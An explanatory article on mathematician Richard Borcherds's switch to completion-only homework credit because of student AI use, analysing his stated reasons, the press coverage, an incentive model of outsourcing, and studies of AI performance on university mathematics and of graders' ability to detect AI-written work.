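# Richard Borcherds's decision to stop grading homework for correctness because of AI

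## What Borcherds changed and what he said

In October 2026 Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that he had stopped grading homework for correctness because so many students were using AI to do it. His students still earn credit for homework, but the credit now depends mainly on whether they complete it. Their grades come largely from exams they take in person without electronic devices. Borcherds gave several reasons for the change, most of them factual claims that can be checked against evidence.

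Borcherds won the Fields Medal in 1998. The International Mathematical Union gives the medal every four years to a few mathematicians under forty, and people often compare it to a Nobel Prize. His most famous result is a proof of the "monstrous moonshine" conjecture, which links the Monster, a very large group of symmetries, to functions from number theory. The medal probably explains why one professor's homework policy made the national news. But it isn't evidence about how undergraduates behave, and on that subject he is one teacher reporting what he sees in his own classes.

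### How homework fits into a mathematics grade

Homework in a university mathematics course usually consists of problem sets that students solve outside class, often one a week. Students in a first calculus course mostly do computations, while those in advanced courses often write proofs, which are arguments that can run to a page or more.

Dartmouth's *Homework and Policies* (2026) describes a fairly typical routine. The instructor posts a problem set at the start of each week on Gradescope, a website for submitting and marking work. Students have until Tuesday night of the following week to submit it, and the course drops each student's lowest score. Students may work together on homework, but giving or receiving any help in an exam violates the college's honor principle. Students could therefore get help with homework long before chatbots existed, but outsourcing, which means handing in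 an AI-produced answer in place of one's own attempt, goes well beyond that.

Many departments pay graders, who are often students themselves, to mark problem sets. In *On Grading*, Knill calls marking one of the least liked parts of teaching and notes that teachers often hand it to assistants or automated systems. He thinks they lose something that way, because marking handwritten work shows a teacher how students actually approach a problem. Marking is also a lot of work. In *why math teachers get grumpy* (2007), an instructor describes a course on writing proofs. Original proofs are hard to write under time pressure, so the instructor put less emphasis on tests and more on homework. That meant marking 45 homeworks every weekend, each with several proofs, and writing comments on all of them.

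Homework can earn correctness credit, which depends on whether the answers are right, or completion credit, which students get for handing in the work, right or wrong. Some courses mix the two. UC Riverside's *Grading Policy* (2025) for a first calculus course, for example, gives half the credit on each quiz for taking it and half for the score.

How much this matters depends on homework's share of the grade, which is usually small. In one version of Math 54, a lower-division course at UC Berkeley, homework counts for 10 percent, quizzes for another 10, and two midterms and a final for the remaining 80. A 2017 mathematics course there counted quizzes and homework together for 25 percent. The Riverside course gives 20 percent to online homework, with unlimited attempts. Washington University in St. Louis' *Course Grades for Math 309, Fall 2015* (2015) gives homework a larger share, with 10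 percent for online exercises and 20 percent for written homework marked by hand.

Raising a homework average from 70 to 95 percent adds 2.5 points out of 100 to a student's grade in Math 54. In the Washington University course, the same improvement across both kinds of homework adds 7.5 points, which can easily be the difference between two letter grades. In some courses, homework marks barely vary. *Using Real Intelligence With Artificial Intelligence*, a note to students at Santa Clara University, points out that exams carry 90 percent of the grade. Nearly everyone's homework average falls between 8.5 and 9.5 out of 10, a difference of about one point in the final score.

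### The change

Borcherds described his new rule to the California Post, a sister paper of the New York Post. Khan (2026) reported on October 25, in *UC Berkeley professor refuses to grade his students’ homework*, that Borcherds now gives credit primarily for completing the assignments and no longer for getting the answers right. Greenwood (2026), in *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*, adds that students have to finish the work on time. The Yeshiva World's *AI TAKES OVER HOMEWORK* reports that course grades now depend largely on supervised exams, which students take in person and without electronic devices.

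A wrong answer on a problem set therefore has little or no direct effect on a student's grade. But a student who still can't handle the same idea in the exam may lose many marks. The word "primarily" leaves some room for other criteria, perhaps including visible effort.

Greenwood and The Yeshiva World do not name the courses, give a starting date, or say how much homework counts toward the grade or whether students still get comments on their work. These details matter for judging the change. If homework was worth 10 percent of the grade in a large calculus course, Borcherds has adjusted a minor component that hardly separated one student from another. If it was worth a third of the grade in an advanced proof-based course, he has moved a large part of the grade onto timed exams, and the instructor with the 45 weekend homeworks had a good reason for doing the opposite.

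### His reasons, as claims

Borcherds makes six claims in support of his decision. Khan reports all of them except the one about online exams, which Tom's Hardware's *Fields Medal-winning UC Berkeley professor ends graded homework due to AI cheating* quotes from the New York Post.

1. Students' use of AI on homework is widespread.
2. Correctness credit gives students an extra incentive to use AI.
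3. Correctness credit penalizes students who are honest.
4. There is no easy way to tell AI work from human work.
5. Paying graders to mark AI work is a waste of time and money.
6. Online exams have the same problem, since average scores go up a lot in them.

Borcherds gave no number for "widespread," and "use" could mean anything from asking a chatbot to explain a definition to having it do the whole problem set. Only outsourcing the work makes the mark meaningless, and students could commonly use AI without commonly doing that. He made a more modest claim about online exams, saying that "several students" used AI to answer the questions.

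Borcherds said that credit for correctness "adds a huge incentive" to use AI. Removing that credit doesn't necessarily remove the whole incentive, since a student with a problem set due at midnight can also use AI to get credit for completion. His argument requires only that noticeably fewer students will do so once wrong answers don't lower their grades.

Whether correctness credit "penalizes students for honesty" depends partly on how a course turns marks into grades. Suppose an honest student scores 7 out of 10 on a problem set and a classmate hands in an AI's perfect 10. On a fixed scale, the honest student keeps the same grade and only looks worse by comparison, but on a curve, where each grade depends on how the rest of the class did, the honest student's grade drops. The 2017 Berkeley mathematics course curved each component this way, including the combined mark for quizzes and homework,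 before adding them up. Greenwood and The Yeshiva World do not report whether Borcherds uses a curve.

Of the six claims, the one about telling AI work from students' own probably matters most. If graders could reliably identify outsourced problem sets, Borcherds could keep giving credit for correctness and penalize the outsourcing. He told the California Post that he could occasionally spot AI work by its characteristic errors, but that AI now "rarely makes obvious mistakes." Looking for errors becomes less effective as AI improves. Detection is also harder in mathematics than in most subjects, because a correct solution to a standard exercise looks much the same whoever wrote it.

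The complaint about graders follows from the others if a grader's job is only to produce a mark. It follows less clearly if graders also write comments, because students who did the work themselves can still learn from the comments, so some of the money spent on graders is still useful. But a grader who can't tell which students did their own work has to comment on everything, including proofs that students submitted without reading.

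Borcherds said he can't tell which students are using AI on online exams, but he notices that the average score "increases a lot." AI use could explain the increase, but so could open notes, extra time, or a friend on the phone. Tom's Hardware quotes no figures from him, and a class average can't separate these explanations. Comparing the same students on similar questions, with and without supervision, would help more, though it would mostly show that supervision matters without showing which kind of help it prevents.

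Greenwood quotes Borcherds calling his solution "not a very good system," and Khan reports that Borcherds doesn't know of a better one. The six claims listed above support his low opinion of the system, because they all criticize correctness credit or online exams, and none gives a reason to think that students who get completion credit will learn the material.

### Where the quotations come from, and what the headlines got wrong

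Most of Borcherds's remarks come from the California Post, including those about widespread AI use, incentives, honesty and the difficulty of recognizing AI work. Tom's Hardware credits the New York Post for his remarks about online exams, but this is most likely the same reporting, since the New York Post's website carried the California Post interview.

The rest is muddier. Greenwood credits an outlet by the name of "The Inc." for the rule about completing homework on time and for a forecast Borcherds made about the future of mathematicians. The Yeshiva World runs the forecast a few lines below a quotation from the California Post, with no separate credit, so readers will naturally assume that it came from there too. Greenwood gives no source at all for "not a very good system." (Newsweek, which ran Greenwood's article, discloses that its staff used an AI assistant to produce it. Whether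 the assistant had anything to do with "The Inc." is anyone's guess.)

The headlines are a bigger problem, because several of them describe a policy that Borcherds doesn't have. Khan's headline says he refuses to grade homework, although the sentence directly below it correctly says that he stopped grading for correctness. Tom's Hardware says he is ending graded homework altogether, and repeats the mistake in its first sentence. Cawley (2026), in *Online exams are now a waste of time*, says he is ending homework grades. The College Fix's *UC Berkeley math professor no longer grades homework over students’ AI use* (2026) goes further in its summary, which says Borcherds believes that his students "are all using" AI, whereas he told the California Post that use is widespread. The Yeshiva World comes closest, saying that a professor "stops grading answers," but it brings in ChatGPT, which he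 doesn't mention in any of the remarks it quotes.

If homework earns completion credit, students lose marks for skipping a problem set but not for getting it wrong. This differs from giving homework no credit at all, which lets a busy student skip it without losing marks. Judging whether Borcherds's change is a good idea therefore requires evaluating completion credit.

### Berkeley leaves the decision to instructors

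Borcherds could make this change on his own because Berkeley does not impose a uniform policy on AI in coursework. In *On our own* (2026), a January article in Berkeley's student newspaper, The Daily Californian, Laura Nelson, a professor of gender and women's studies, said that faculty had very little direction from the university until the summer of 2025, when the provost's office sent out resources on AI in education. That same summer the Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, urged instructors to put a clear statement about AI in each syllabus and offered three models to copy: "Full AI," "Some AI" and "No AI."

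The paper's data staff then collected 36 course policies by writing to professors and department heads. Half fit the Senate's middle option, which allows limited use of AI but rules out anything that would count as plagiarism if a human had written it. Almost 60 percent allowed some use. Only two courses encouraged AI, both upper-division engineering courses, and every humanities course prohibited it. The article also mentions humanities courses that require students to disclose their AI use, which is hard to reconcile with a ban in all of them. The counts show that Berkeley's instructors disagree, but they are a poor guide to how many fall on each side, because the sample is small and some of the people the paper approached declined to share their policies. The paper also counted mathematics as engineering, so mathematicians' policies can't be separated out from the published counts.

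The Yeshiva World reports, without naming its source, that Berkeley looked at AI detectors, which estimate whether AI wrote a text, and found them too unreliable to adopt across the campus.

Borcherds's rule changes what students gain by using AI, whereas the Senate's three statements set out what they may do with it. The rule would work the same way whether he permits AI or forbids it. That is a sensible approach for someone who believes he can't detect AI use, since an unenforceable ban mostly restricts students who would have followed the rules anyway. Eric Neuscamman, who teaches introductory chemistry at Berkeley, similarly told the Daily Californian that it matters more, now that students have these tools, for a course to reward the kind of studying that leads to learning.

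### His doubts about mathematics as a career

Five years ago, Greenwood reports, Borcherds thought mathematics was one of the fields relatively safe from AI. Now he doesn't know what to tell students who are considering a career in it. He said that if AI keeps improving at its present rate, within a few years "there'll be nothing human mathematicians can do that AI can't do ..."

Borcherds's argument about grading doesn't depend on this forecast about the future of the profession. For correctness credit to break down, AI only has to solve undergraduate exercises, which is far easier than outdoing every research mathematician.

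Other mathematicians give students more encouraging advice. In *Interview with Micah Zarin*, a June 2026 post on the blog Azimuth, the author recalls being surprised by Zarin's fear that AI would make a career in mathematics pointless. He suggested that Zarin do mathematics with AI, both to get over the fear and to keep up with new developments. The post came out months before Borcherds's remarks, so it isn't a reply to them. The two are less opposed than they look, because working with AI is good advice for as long as human mathematicians have something to add. Borcherds worries that this period may last only a few years, which is not long for a student who has yet to start a doctorate.

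## What each grading rule rewards when AI can do the homework

Borcherds claims that giving credit for correct homework adds to students' incentive to use AI and penalizes honest students. Simple arithmetic can test both claims. Suppose a student must decide whether to do a course's homework or hand in AI's answers, and wants both a good grade and free time. The model below measures both in course points, with 100 points for the whole course, so that they can be compared.

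### The student's choice

The model has eight quantities:

- w is homework's share of the course grade. A supervised exam makes up the rest, 1 − w.
- p and q are the homework scores, out of 100, that the student's own work and AI's work would earn.
- c is the effort that AI saves, measured as the number of course points the student would give up to avoid the work.
- e1 and e0 are the student's exam scores, out of 100, with and without the practice that homework provides.
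- d is the probability that the instructor catches the outsourcing, and F is the penalty in course points.

A student who does the work earns wp + (1 − w)e1 and pays c in effort. A student who outsources earns wq + (1 − w)e0 and loses dF on average. Outsourcing therefore pays when

w(q − p) + c > (1 − w)(e1 − e0) + dF

The left side is the extra homework marks plus the saved effort. The right side is the expected penalty plus the exam marks the student loses by not practicing. This assumes a supervised exam. In an unsupervised online exam, AI can answer the exam questions too, so a student who skips the practice loses very few marks.

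Completion credit removes the term w(q − p), because students now earn the same credit for their own work as for AI's. It doesn't change c, so the motive to outsource is weaker but still there.

If homework earns no credit, w is zero and the exam has full weight. Handing in AI's answers gains the student nothing, so the alternative to doing the homework is skipping it. The student skips it when c is greater than e1 − e0.

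The temptation added by correctness credit depends heavily on w. In the Santa Clara University course described earlier, the credit adds only about a point for most students, too little to be a "huge incentive." In a course where homework counts for 30 percent, a student whose homework would score 70 without AI and 98 with it would gain 8.4 points on the course grade by using AI. Chirikov (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* that grades in AI-exposed courses rose more where homework carried more weight, which fits this part of the model.

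### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. Homework counts for 20 percent of the grade (w = 0.2). The student would score 75 on the homework without help, and AI would score 98. The student would score 78 on the exam with practice and 65 without it. The instructor can't detect outsourcing, so d = 0.

Outsourcing adds 0.2 × 23 = 4.6 points to this student's final grade through homework and subtracts 0.8 × 13 = 10.4 points through the exam, so the grade drops from 77.4 to 71.6. A student who understood this in September, and didn't mind the work much, would do the homework.

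But the exam is months away and the problem set is due tonight. Suppose the student counts the exam loss at 5.2 points, half its true size, and values the saved effort at 3 points. Under correctness credit, outsourcing gains 4.6 + 3 = 7.6 points, which exceeds the 5.2-point loss, so the student outsources. Borcherds's change to completion credit helps this student because outsourcing then gains 3 points, less than the loss, so the student does the work.

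Now suppose the saved effort is worth 6, perhaps because the student has a job. This student outsources under both correctness credit (10.6 against 5.2) and completion credit (6 against 5.2). With no homework credit, the exam counts for the whole grade, and half of the 13-point loss is 6.5, just enough above 6 to get the student to practice.

The table gives the value of c, in course points, above which a student in this example stops doing the work.

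| Grading rule | Student who counts the exam loss in full | Student who counts it at half |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness credit | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| Completion credit | 10.4 | 5.2 |
| No credit | 13 | 6.5 |

Credit for correctness gives a student who counts the exam loss at half almost no reason to do the homework themselves. The 4.6 points gained by using AI nearly cancel the 5.2 points of exam loss the student counts, so the student is better off using AI even if it saves very little effort. Borcherds's claim about incentives is right about this student, although the same 4.6 points matter much less to one who takes the exam seriously from the start.

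### Why correct answers used to be worth rewarding

The sign of the term w(q − p) changed as AI improved, even though the grading rule stayed the same. Suppose an older AI system would have scored 50 on the same homework. The term would then have been 0.2 × (50 − 75) = −5, so correctness credit would have discouraged outsourcing by five points.

The incentive to outsource homework to AI changed first for weaker students. If homework counts for 20% of the course grade and AI scores 98 on it, a student who would score 60 alone gains 7.6 points in the course by outsourcing, while one who would score 95 gains 0.6. The students who most need the practice therefore gain the most by skipping it.

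More careful models by economists give similar results. Adilov and Cline (2026), in *The Carrot or the Stick?*, compare two ways to motivate students: an easy course that rewards effort with a high grade, and a hard one that students have to work to pass. They find that effort falls as AI gets better, and that beyond some level of AI capability the hard course stops motivating students.

The model in *Course design in the age of AI* (Davies, 2026) is closer to the one used here. A student faces a series of tasks and either works on each one, which takes effort and builds skill, or delegates it to AI, which takes no effort and builds none. The student is entirely short-sighted and so places no value on skill, which is the same as setting the exam loss to zero. The teacher can't change the rewards and can only choose the kind of tasks. Davies finds that early tasks should depend less on applying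 a given method and more on working out which method to use, because students are then less tempted to delegate. They still learn less than they would without AI.

Davies then assumes that AI also makes a student's own effort more productive. Under that assumption, better AI speeds up learning for skilled students but slows it for less skilled ones, because their temptation to delegate grows faster than the benefit they get from working with AI.

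Holmstrom and Milgrom's much older paper, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), helps explain why rewarding right answers ever made sense. They studied how an employer should pay for a job when the employer can measure only some parts of it. One example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right, and that a fixed wage is sometimes better than any bonus for the measurable part.

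In their two-task version, the best reward for the measured task is (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) divided by a positive term that reflects risk. B1 is the value to the employer of a little more of the measured task, and B2 is the value of a little more of the unmeasured one. C12 is negative if doing more of one task makes the other easier, and positive if the two compete for the worker's effort. C22 is positive and measures how quickly the unmeasured task gets more burdensome as the worker does more of it.

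For homework, the measured task is producing correct answers and the unmeasured one is learning. An instructor has no use for the answers themselves, so B1 is about zero. Rewarding correct answers then makes sense only if C12 is negative, meaning that getting the answers right and learning the material go together. They used to go together for most students, because the usual way to produce correct proofs was to learn how to prove things. Students can now get answers from AI without learning the material, and *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) reports that homework scores stopped predicting exam scores in some courses. As C12 approaches zero, the best reward for correct answers does too.

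This is probably the best theoretical argument for Borcherds's decision, but the analogy with employment is imperfect in two ways. First, an instructor can eventually measure learning with an exam and reward it directly, while the employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can't reward the unmeasured task. Second, a fixed wage produces good work in their model only because they assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and may even enjoy it. A student who dislikes every minute of a problem set will earn completion credit in whatever way is quickest.

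### Detection and punishment

The term dF comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time, given the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, only the product of the two matters, so a rare, severe penalty deters as well as a common, mild one if that product is the same. The rare, severe penalty is also cheaper because it takes fewer police.

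A university could try to save correctness credit in the same way, but the fewer outsourcers it catches, the more severely it has to punish them. In the example, the student who values saved effort at 3 is 2.4 points better off outsourcing under correctness credit. If the instructor catches half of all outsourcing, a penalty of 5 points is enough to deter this student. If the instructor catches 2 percent, the penalty has to exceed 120 points, which is more than the entire course is worth, so the university would need something like suspension.

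Becker also mentions a common belief among people with judicial experience that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. If this is true of students, a severe penalty that is almost never imposed will deter even less cheating than you would expect from multiplying its severity by its probability.

False accusations weaken the deterrent. Suppose an instructor catches outsourcers with probability d but also wrongly accuses honest students with probability a. Honest students then expect to lose aF, so the deterrent shrinks from dF to (d − a)F. If an AI detector flags 10 percent of outsourced problem sets and 5 percent of honest ones, the deterrent is half what it would be without false accusations, and raising F hurts the honest students too. Tests are needed to measure how often graders and detectors succeed in practice, but Borcherds evidently thinks d is close to zero.

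The penalty can also be hard to apply when the instructor does suspect a violation. Many of the Berkeley course policies that The Daily Californian collected allow some AI use. A student in those courses can say that the chatbot only gave a hint, and the instructor may have no way to disprove it.

### Does correctness credit penalize honesty?

In the example, an honest student gets 75 on homework, and an otherwise identical classmate who outsources it gets 98. The honest student still finishes the course 5.8 points ahead, 77.4 to 71.6, because the classmate didn't practice for the exam.

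With these invented scores, the two students tie when the homework weight w is 13/36, or about 36 percent. Above that, the outsourcer gets the better grade. Most of the mathematics courses described earlier give homework less weight, so in this example the honest student's supervised exam score would more than make up for the lower homework mark.

A more troublesome classmate does the problem set properly, learns from it, and then hands in AI's cleaner solutions. This classmate gets 98 on homework and 78 on the exam, for a total of 82. The honest student learned just as much but finishes 4.6 points behind, only because they handed in their own mistakes. Borcherds is right about this case, and also about the student who already knows the material from high school and can have AI do the homework without losing anything on the exam.

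The penalty is larger for students who struggle, since they hand in more mistakes, and it matters more when a course sets grades by rank. Suppose the honest student is third in the class with 77.4 points, just ahead of three classmates with 76, 75 and 74, and the top three get an A. The three classmates have all done the homework, and now they replace their written answers with AI's. If each gains 4.6 points, they finish with 80.6, 79.6 and 78.6. The honest student drops to sixth place and loses the A without having done anything differently. (Had the three outsourced the homework instead of practicing, they would have lost 5.8 points each and been no threat.)

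Curving each component separately, as the 2017 Berkeley course did, can be even harsher. If nearly everyone hands in AI's answers and scores about 98, a student who honestly earns a 75 is far below the rest of the class, and a curve that stretches small differences will widen the gap.

Grading students against one another once gave some protection against copying from classmates. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) describes a grading scheme for programming assignments that compares students' solutions with one another. A student who gives a friend a clever idea can lower their own grade, because the friend moves up in the ranking. Students in a mathematics course graded on a curve have the same reason to keep their answers to themselves. Ranking doesn't limit help from a chatbot, which isn't being graded and will give the same help to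 the whole class.

With completion credit, honest students don't lose homework marks for wrong answers. This holds with or without a curve, because students can't raise their rank by handing in better homework. Honest students still put in effort that others avoid, and no grading rule can give that effort back.

### Objections to completion credit

Completion credit could reward careless work. Suppose a student spends ten minutes on homework that would score 30. They would earn 9 fewer course points than for an honest 75 under correctness credit, but would lose nothing under completion credit until the exam. An instructor can refuse credit for work that shows no effort, but AI is very good at producing pages that look like effort, so this check will mostly catch honest students who got stuck halfway. A better reply is that many careless students would have handed in AI's answers under correctness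 credit anyway. Completion credit therefore weakens the incentive to work carefully only for students who are careless but unwilling to have AI do the work.

Another objection to completion credit is that students lose a reason to get the answer right. The model holds p fixed, but a real student can raise it by spending another hour on a proof. Raising a homework mark from 75 to 85 earns 2 course points under correctness credit and none under completion credit. In Davies's equations, when a task depends on effort alone, the student works on it if half of a "motivation" parameter is at least as large as the AI's output. Attaching a bigger grade to the task can raise that parameter, so higher stakes can lead to more honest work. Higher stakes have this effect because Davies's student can outproduce the AI by trying harder. Homework marks stop at 100, though, so a student can beat an AI that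 scores 98 by at most 2 marks, or 0.4 course points.

The timing of the reward matters too. Davies cites a model by Shaikh in which teachers of cumulative subjects should give early tasks more weight, so that students build the foundations. Mathematics is highly cumulative, but a rule that moves the reward for correct work to a final exam does the opposite. Supervised quizzes early in the term would restore some of the early reward, but they would take class time.

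The most serious objection is that if nobody checks whether the answers are right, students may not find out that they are wrong until the exam. A grader can still mark every error on a page that earns full credit, but a department that shares Borcherds's view of paying graders may well stop doing so. Practice would then teach students less. Suppose that without feedback it raises the exam score only to 74 instead of 78. The short-sighted student then counts an exam loss from outsourcing of 3.6 points instead of 5.2, so one who values the saved effort at 4 switches from working to outsourcing. Cutting feedback can therefore undo part of what completion credit achieves. Posting worked solutions after the deadline is an inexpensive partial remedy, at least for students who read them.

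### Why not give no credit at all?

Several educators would go further than Borcherds. ASCD's *What If We Stopped Grading Homework?* (2026), a blog post from an association for school educators, argues that taking homework out of the grade removes the incentive to copy. Northern Illinois University's teaching center suggests using problem sets purely as practice and checking what students have learned with in-class quizzes. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report from a workshop on computing courses, similarly says that high-stakes credit should rest mainly on work instructors can verify directly, while take-home work can serve as practice.

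The model gives this idea some support. Completion credit rewards students for handing in homework, whether they do it themselves or outsource it. It also takes weight away from the exam, which does reward doing the work. So the student who values saved effort at 6 practices when homework earns no credit, but outsources it when it earns completion credit.

But completion credit does help students who would never outsource their homework and skip it only because they are busy. A student who values the saved effort at 8 and counts the exam loss at half, or 6.5, will skip the homework if it earns no credit. With completion credit, the student would also lose 20 homework points by skipping, and so does the homework.

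Among students who discount the exam loss by half, giving no credit gets more work only from willing outsourcers with c between 5.2 and 6.5, while completion credit gets more from honest students with c between 6.5 and 25.2. Completion credit therefore looks like the better choice unless nearly everyone is willing to outsource. It would take experiments to learn how students really respond to homework credit, but the model gives a reason to keep the weight small. At 5 percent, a willing outsourcer does the work up to a c of about 6.2, nearly as high as with no credit, and an honest but busy student still does it up to about 11.2.

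### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that homework is a chore, but some students like mathematics. For them c is small or even negative, and they will do the problems under any rule. The model also assumes that AI use is all or nothing, whereas students can ask a chatbot to explain a step and then finish the proof themselves. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) model AI as both a tutor and a ghostwriter. Tutoring makes studying more productive, while ghostwriting breaks the link between students' own work and the quality of what they hand in, so they put in less effort and learn less. In their experiment, which used essays, students with access to AI also enjoyed the task more. An instructor who wants students to use AI as a tutor has no reason to prefer correctness credit, because it rewards ghostwriting at least as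 much as tutoring.

Norms are missing as well. Becker allows for them with a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to break the law. *Mathematical Modelling of Ethical AI Use in Higher Education* (2026) models them more directly as a game in which students are worse off when they behave differently from their peers, a penalty that reflects feelings of unfairness and free-riding. Games like this have two stable outcomes, one where nearly everyone follows the rules and one where hardly anyone does. A modest change in grading could then have almost no effect in a class where outsourcing is already normal, but a surprisingly large one in a class that is close to switching from one outcome to the other.

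Finally, students may misjudge how much they are learning. Contractor and Reyes asked students who had worked without AI how much AI would have raised their test scores, and these students overestimated the benefit. In the invented example, a student who expects to get 71.5 on the exam after outsourcing the homework, when the true figure is 65, expects to lose 5.2 points. A student who knows the true figure but cares half as much counts the same loss, so the two make the same choices about homework. They need different remedies, because a supervised quiz in the third week could correct the first student's forecast, but it would give the second student a reason to change only if it also counted toward the grade.

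## Tests of whether AI can do mathematics homework and whether graders can tell

In the invented example, AI could score 98 on the homework without the instructor noticing. Borcherds thinks real courses are much like this. He says AI now rarely makes obvious mistakes, and Greenwood quotes him as saying there is "no easy way" to tell its work from a human's. Researchers have tested the claim about mistakes several times by having people mark AI's answers. There is less evidence on whether graders can recognize those answers, but most of it also supports him.

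### AI's marks on university mathematics

By March 2025, AI could pass the first year of a mathematics degree. In *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o all 33 questions from the eight exams that first-year students took at a British university. They collected five answers to each question, copied them by hand into 40 exam scripts, and mixed these with the students' scripts. As far as the researchers know, the markers did not know at the start that some scripts came from AI. AI averaged 71.1 out of 100, a low first-class mark, and the 128 students averaged 69.1. The researchers call their result a crude lower bound because they used one short prompt and gave the AI no lecture notes.

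Many of the mistakes in those scripts were odd enough to help a suspicious marker. AI often did the algebra correctly and then got the final number wrong. In one number theory question, it solved an equation modulo 40, ignored the result in the next part, and confused 40 with 41. It also "proved" false statements, such as that the invertible 2 × 2 matrices with positive determinant and positive trace form a group. (They don't. A rotation by 60 degrees has positive trace, but doing it twice gives a rotation by 120 degrees, which has negative trace.)

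In the 2025 blog post *Why AI Can't Actually Do Your Math Homework*, a grader describes spotting AI homework through errors like these, without software, but calls this "a window that's rapidly closing." The post is one person's testimony, and graders who say they can tell are judging from the cases they caught, since they can't count the ones they missed.

*Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (Ding, Soldà and colleagues, 2025) compared two OpenAI models released four months apart in 2024, GPT-4o and the later o1-preview. Both models took two take-home exams from a third-year algorithms course at ETH Zurich, with eight exercises in total. Students had two weeks for each exam and had to prove that their algorithms worked. GPT-4o narrowly failed both exams, with 46 and 56 percent, while o1-preview passed them with 62 and 92 percent. The graders,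 who didn't know that any answers came from AI, found unjustified claims in seven of GPT-4o's eight answers and three of o1-preview's. Plausible but invalid arguments appeared in six of GPT-4o's answers and one of o1-preview's.

A test at Peking University found a similar jump. In *AI for Mathematics*, Ju and Dong (2026) gave five models 100 problems from final exams in 11 undergraduate subjects and had experts mark the answers. GPT-4 scored below 60 out of 100, while several newer models, built to reason at length before answering, scored above 90. One of the newer models, o3-mini, averaged 84.4 on 58 problems from the university's PhD qualifying exams.

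Ju and Dong warn that some of these problems may have been in the models' training data. This is a serious objection to using the results to measure how well AI reasons, but it matters much less for homework. Instructors often assign textbook exercises whose solutions are already online, and a student gets the same credit whether the AI reproduced a solution from its training data or worked it out.

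### Proofs at the level of advanced courses

The test in *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest match to homework in an advanced course. It used 272 proof problems at upper-undergraduate and early-graduate level, mostly from textbooks and qualifying exams, and all reworded. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking five models' answers on a scale from 0 to 1. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, meaning that it was complete apart from small gaps in the explanation.

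Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 86.4 percent of the problems, with an average score of 0.91. GPT-5 Pro passed 76.8 percent and averaged 0.84. The researchers found solutions online for 88 problems and none for 126. Average scores for the two groups differed by less than 0.02, so the models were not simply reproducing answers from the web.

Results depended heavily on the subject. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both passed every problem in differential equations, but Gemini passed 72.7 percent and Claude 27.3 percent of those in combinatorics, where a proof often requires inventing an object instead of following a standard method. An instructor teaching combinatorics in late 2025, when these models were current, could still have expected some incorrect AI homework.

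Competition results show how quickly such weaknesses can disappear. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a project that continually tests new models on new problems. On the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof competition for high-school students, the best model available beforehand scored just under 5 percent. A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 98 percent on the new olympiad's six problems, with AI graders marking the solutions and people reviewing the grading. In December 2025, the official jury of the Putnam, a very hard competition for undergraduates, gave another AI system 86 percent on its 12 problems, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants. The jury knew that the solutions came from AI when it graded them.

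Some recent scores are lower. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 200 undergraduate proof problems, and it scored 64.5 out of 100. On 45 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, it scored 48.9.

But these scores don't measure how well AI would do on a typical problem set. Kong and colleagues wanted a hard test, so they first removed problems that leading models reliably solved. They also used software that checked each proof eight times and accepted it only if every check found it correct, a far stricter standard than a tired student grader would apply. The results do show that AI still fails on some undergraduate problems, and a student who hasn't done the work will have trouble knowing which ones.

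Few homework exercises are as hard as the research problems AI has solved, which is further evidence that ordinary exercises are not a serious obstacle for it. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous conjecture about polynomials, in the summer of 2026. In September, mathematicians used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that AI can now produce a decent research result within an hour, with little or no human help.

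### The mistakes that remain

Borcherds said that *obvious* mistakes are now rare, which the tests support better than a claim that AI makes no mistakes. Gonzalez and colleagues found many proofs that were well organized and almost right but had a fatal gap, such as confusing pointwise and uniform convergence. Students have long confused these too, so a grader who finds this mistake knows that the proof is wrong but not who wrote it.

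Such mistakes also slow down marking. The ETH graders complained about arguments that were confidently written and looked well structured but were invalid. Refuting each one took much longer than checking a correct solution. This adds to Borcherds's complaint about paying people to mark AI's work. Evidence from early 2026 suggests that having AI do the marking wouldn't fix the problem yet. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best of the seven AI graders that Gonzalez and colleagues tested, passed 38 percent of the proofs that human experts had failed.

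A more useful clue is a method that the course hasn't taught. In the British exams, AI did worst in the module on integration, averaging 53.8 against the students' 66.8, because it relied on results that students usually meet in their third year. Gonzalez and colleagues found the same problem in more advanced subjects, where their experts often took off half the marks or more when a model used a powerful theorem to skip the main step of the exercise.

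A first-year student who cites a third-year theorem looks suspicious, although keen students read ahead and some learn from older friends. A student using a chatbot can also easily avoid citing such theorems by pasting in the lecture notes and telling it to use nothing else.

An instructor could also set a trap by asking students to prove something false. MathArena tested models this way, altering statements from recent papers to make them false and asking for proofs. GPT-5.5 avoided the trap 72 percent of the time, but many other models did so less than 20 percent of the time and otherwise produced a "proof." These were research-level statements, though, and a false claim in a second-year exercise is much easier to notice. Honest students fall for such traps too, and those who don't may spend an evening on a problem with no solution.

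### Can graders recognize AI's work?

The ETH experiment gives the most direct evidence from a proof-based course. After the marking, the researchers told the graders that AI had written some of the answers. One grader had been suspicious while marking one of the eight exercises. All the others said they couldn't tell AI's answers from the students', even once they knew which ones AI had written.

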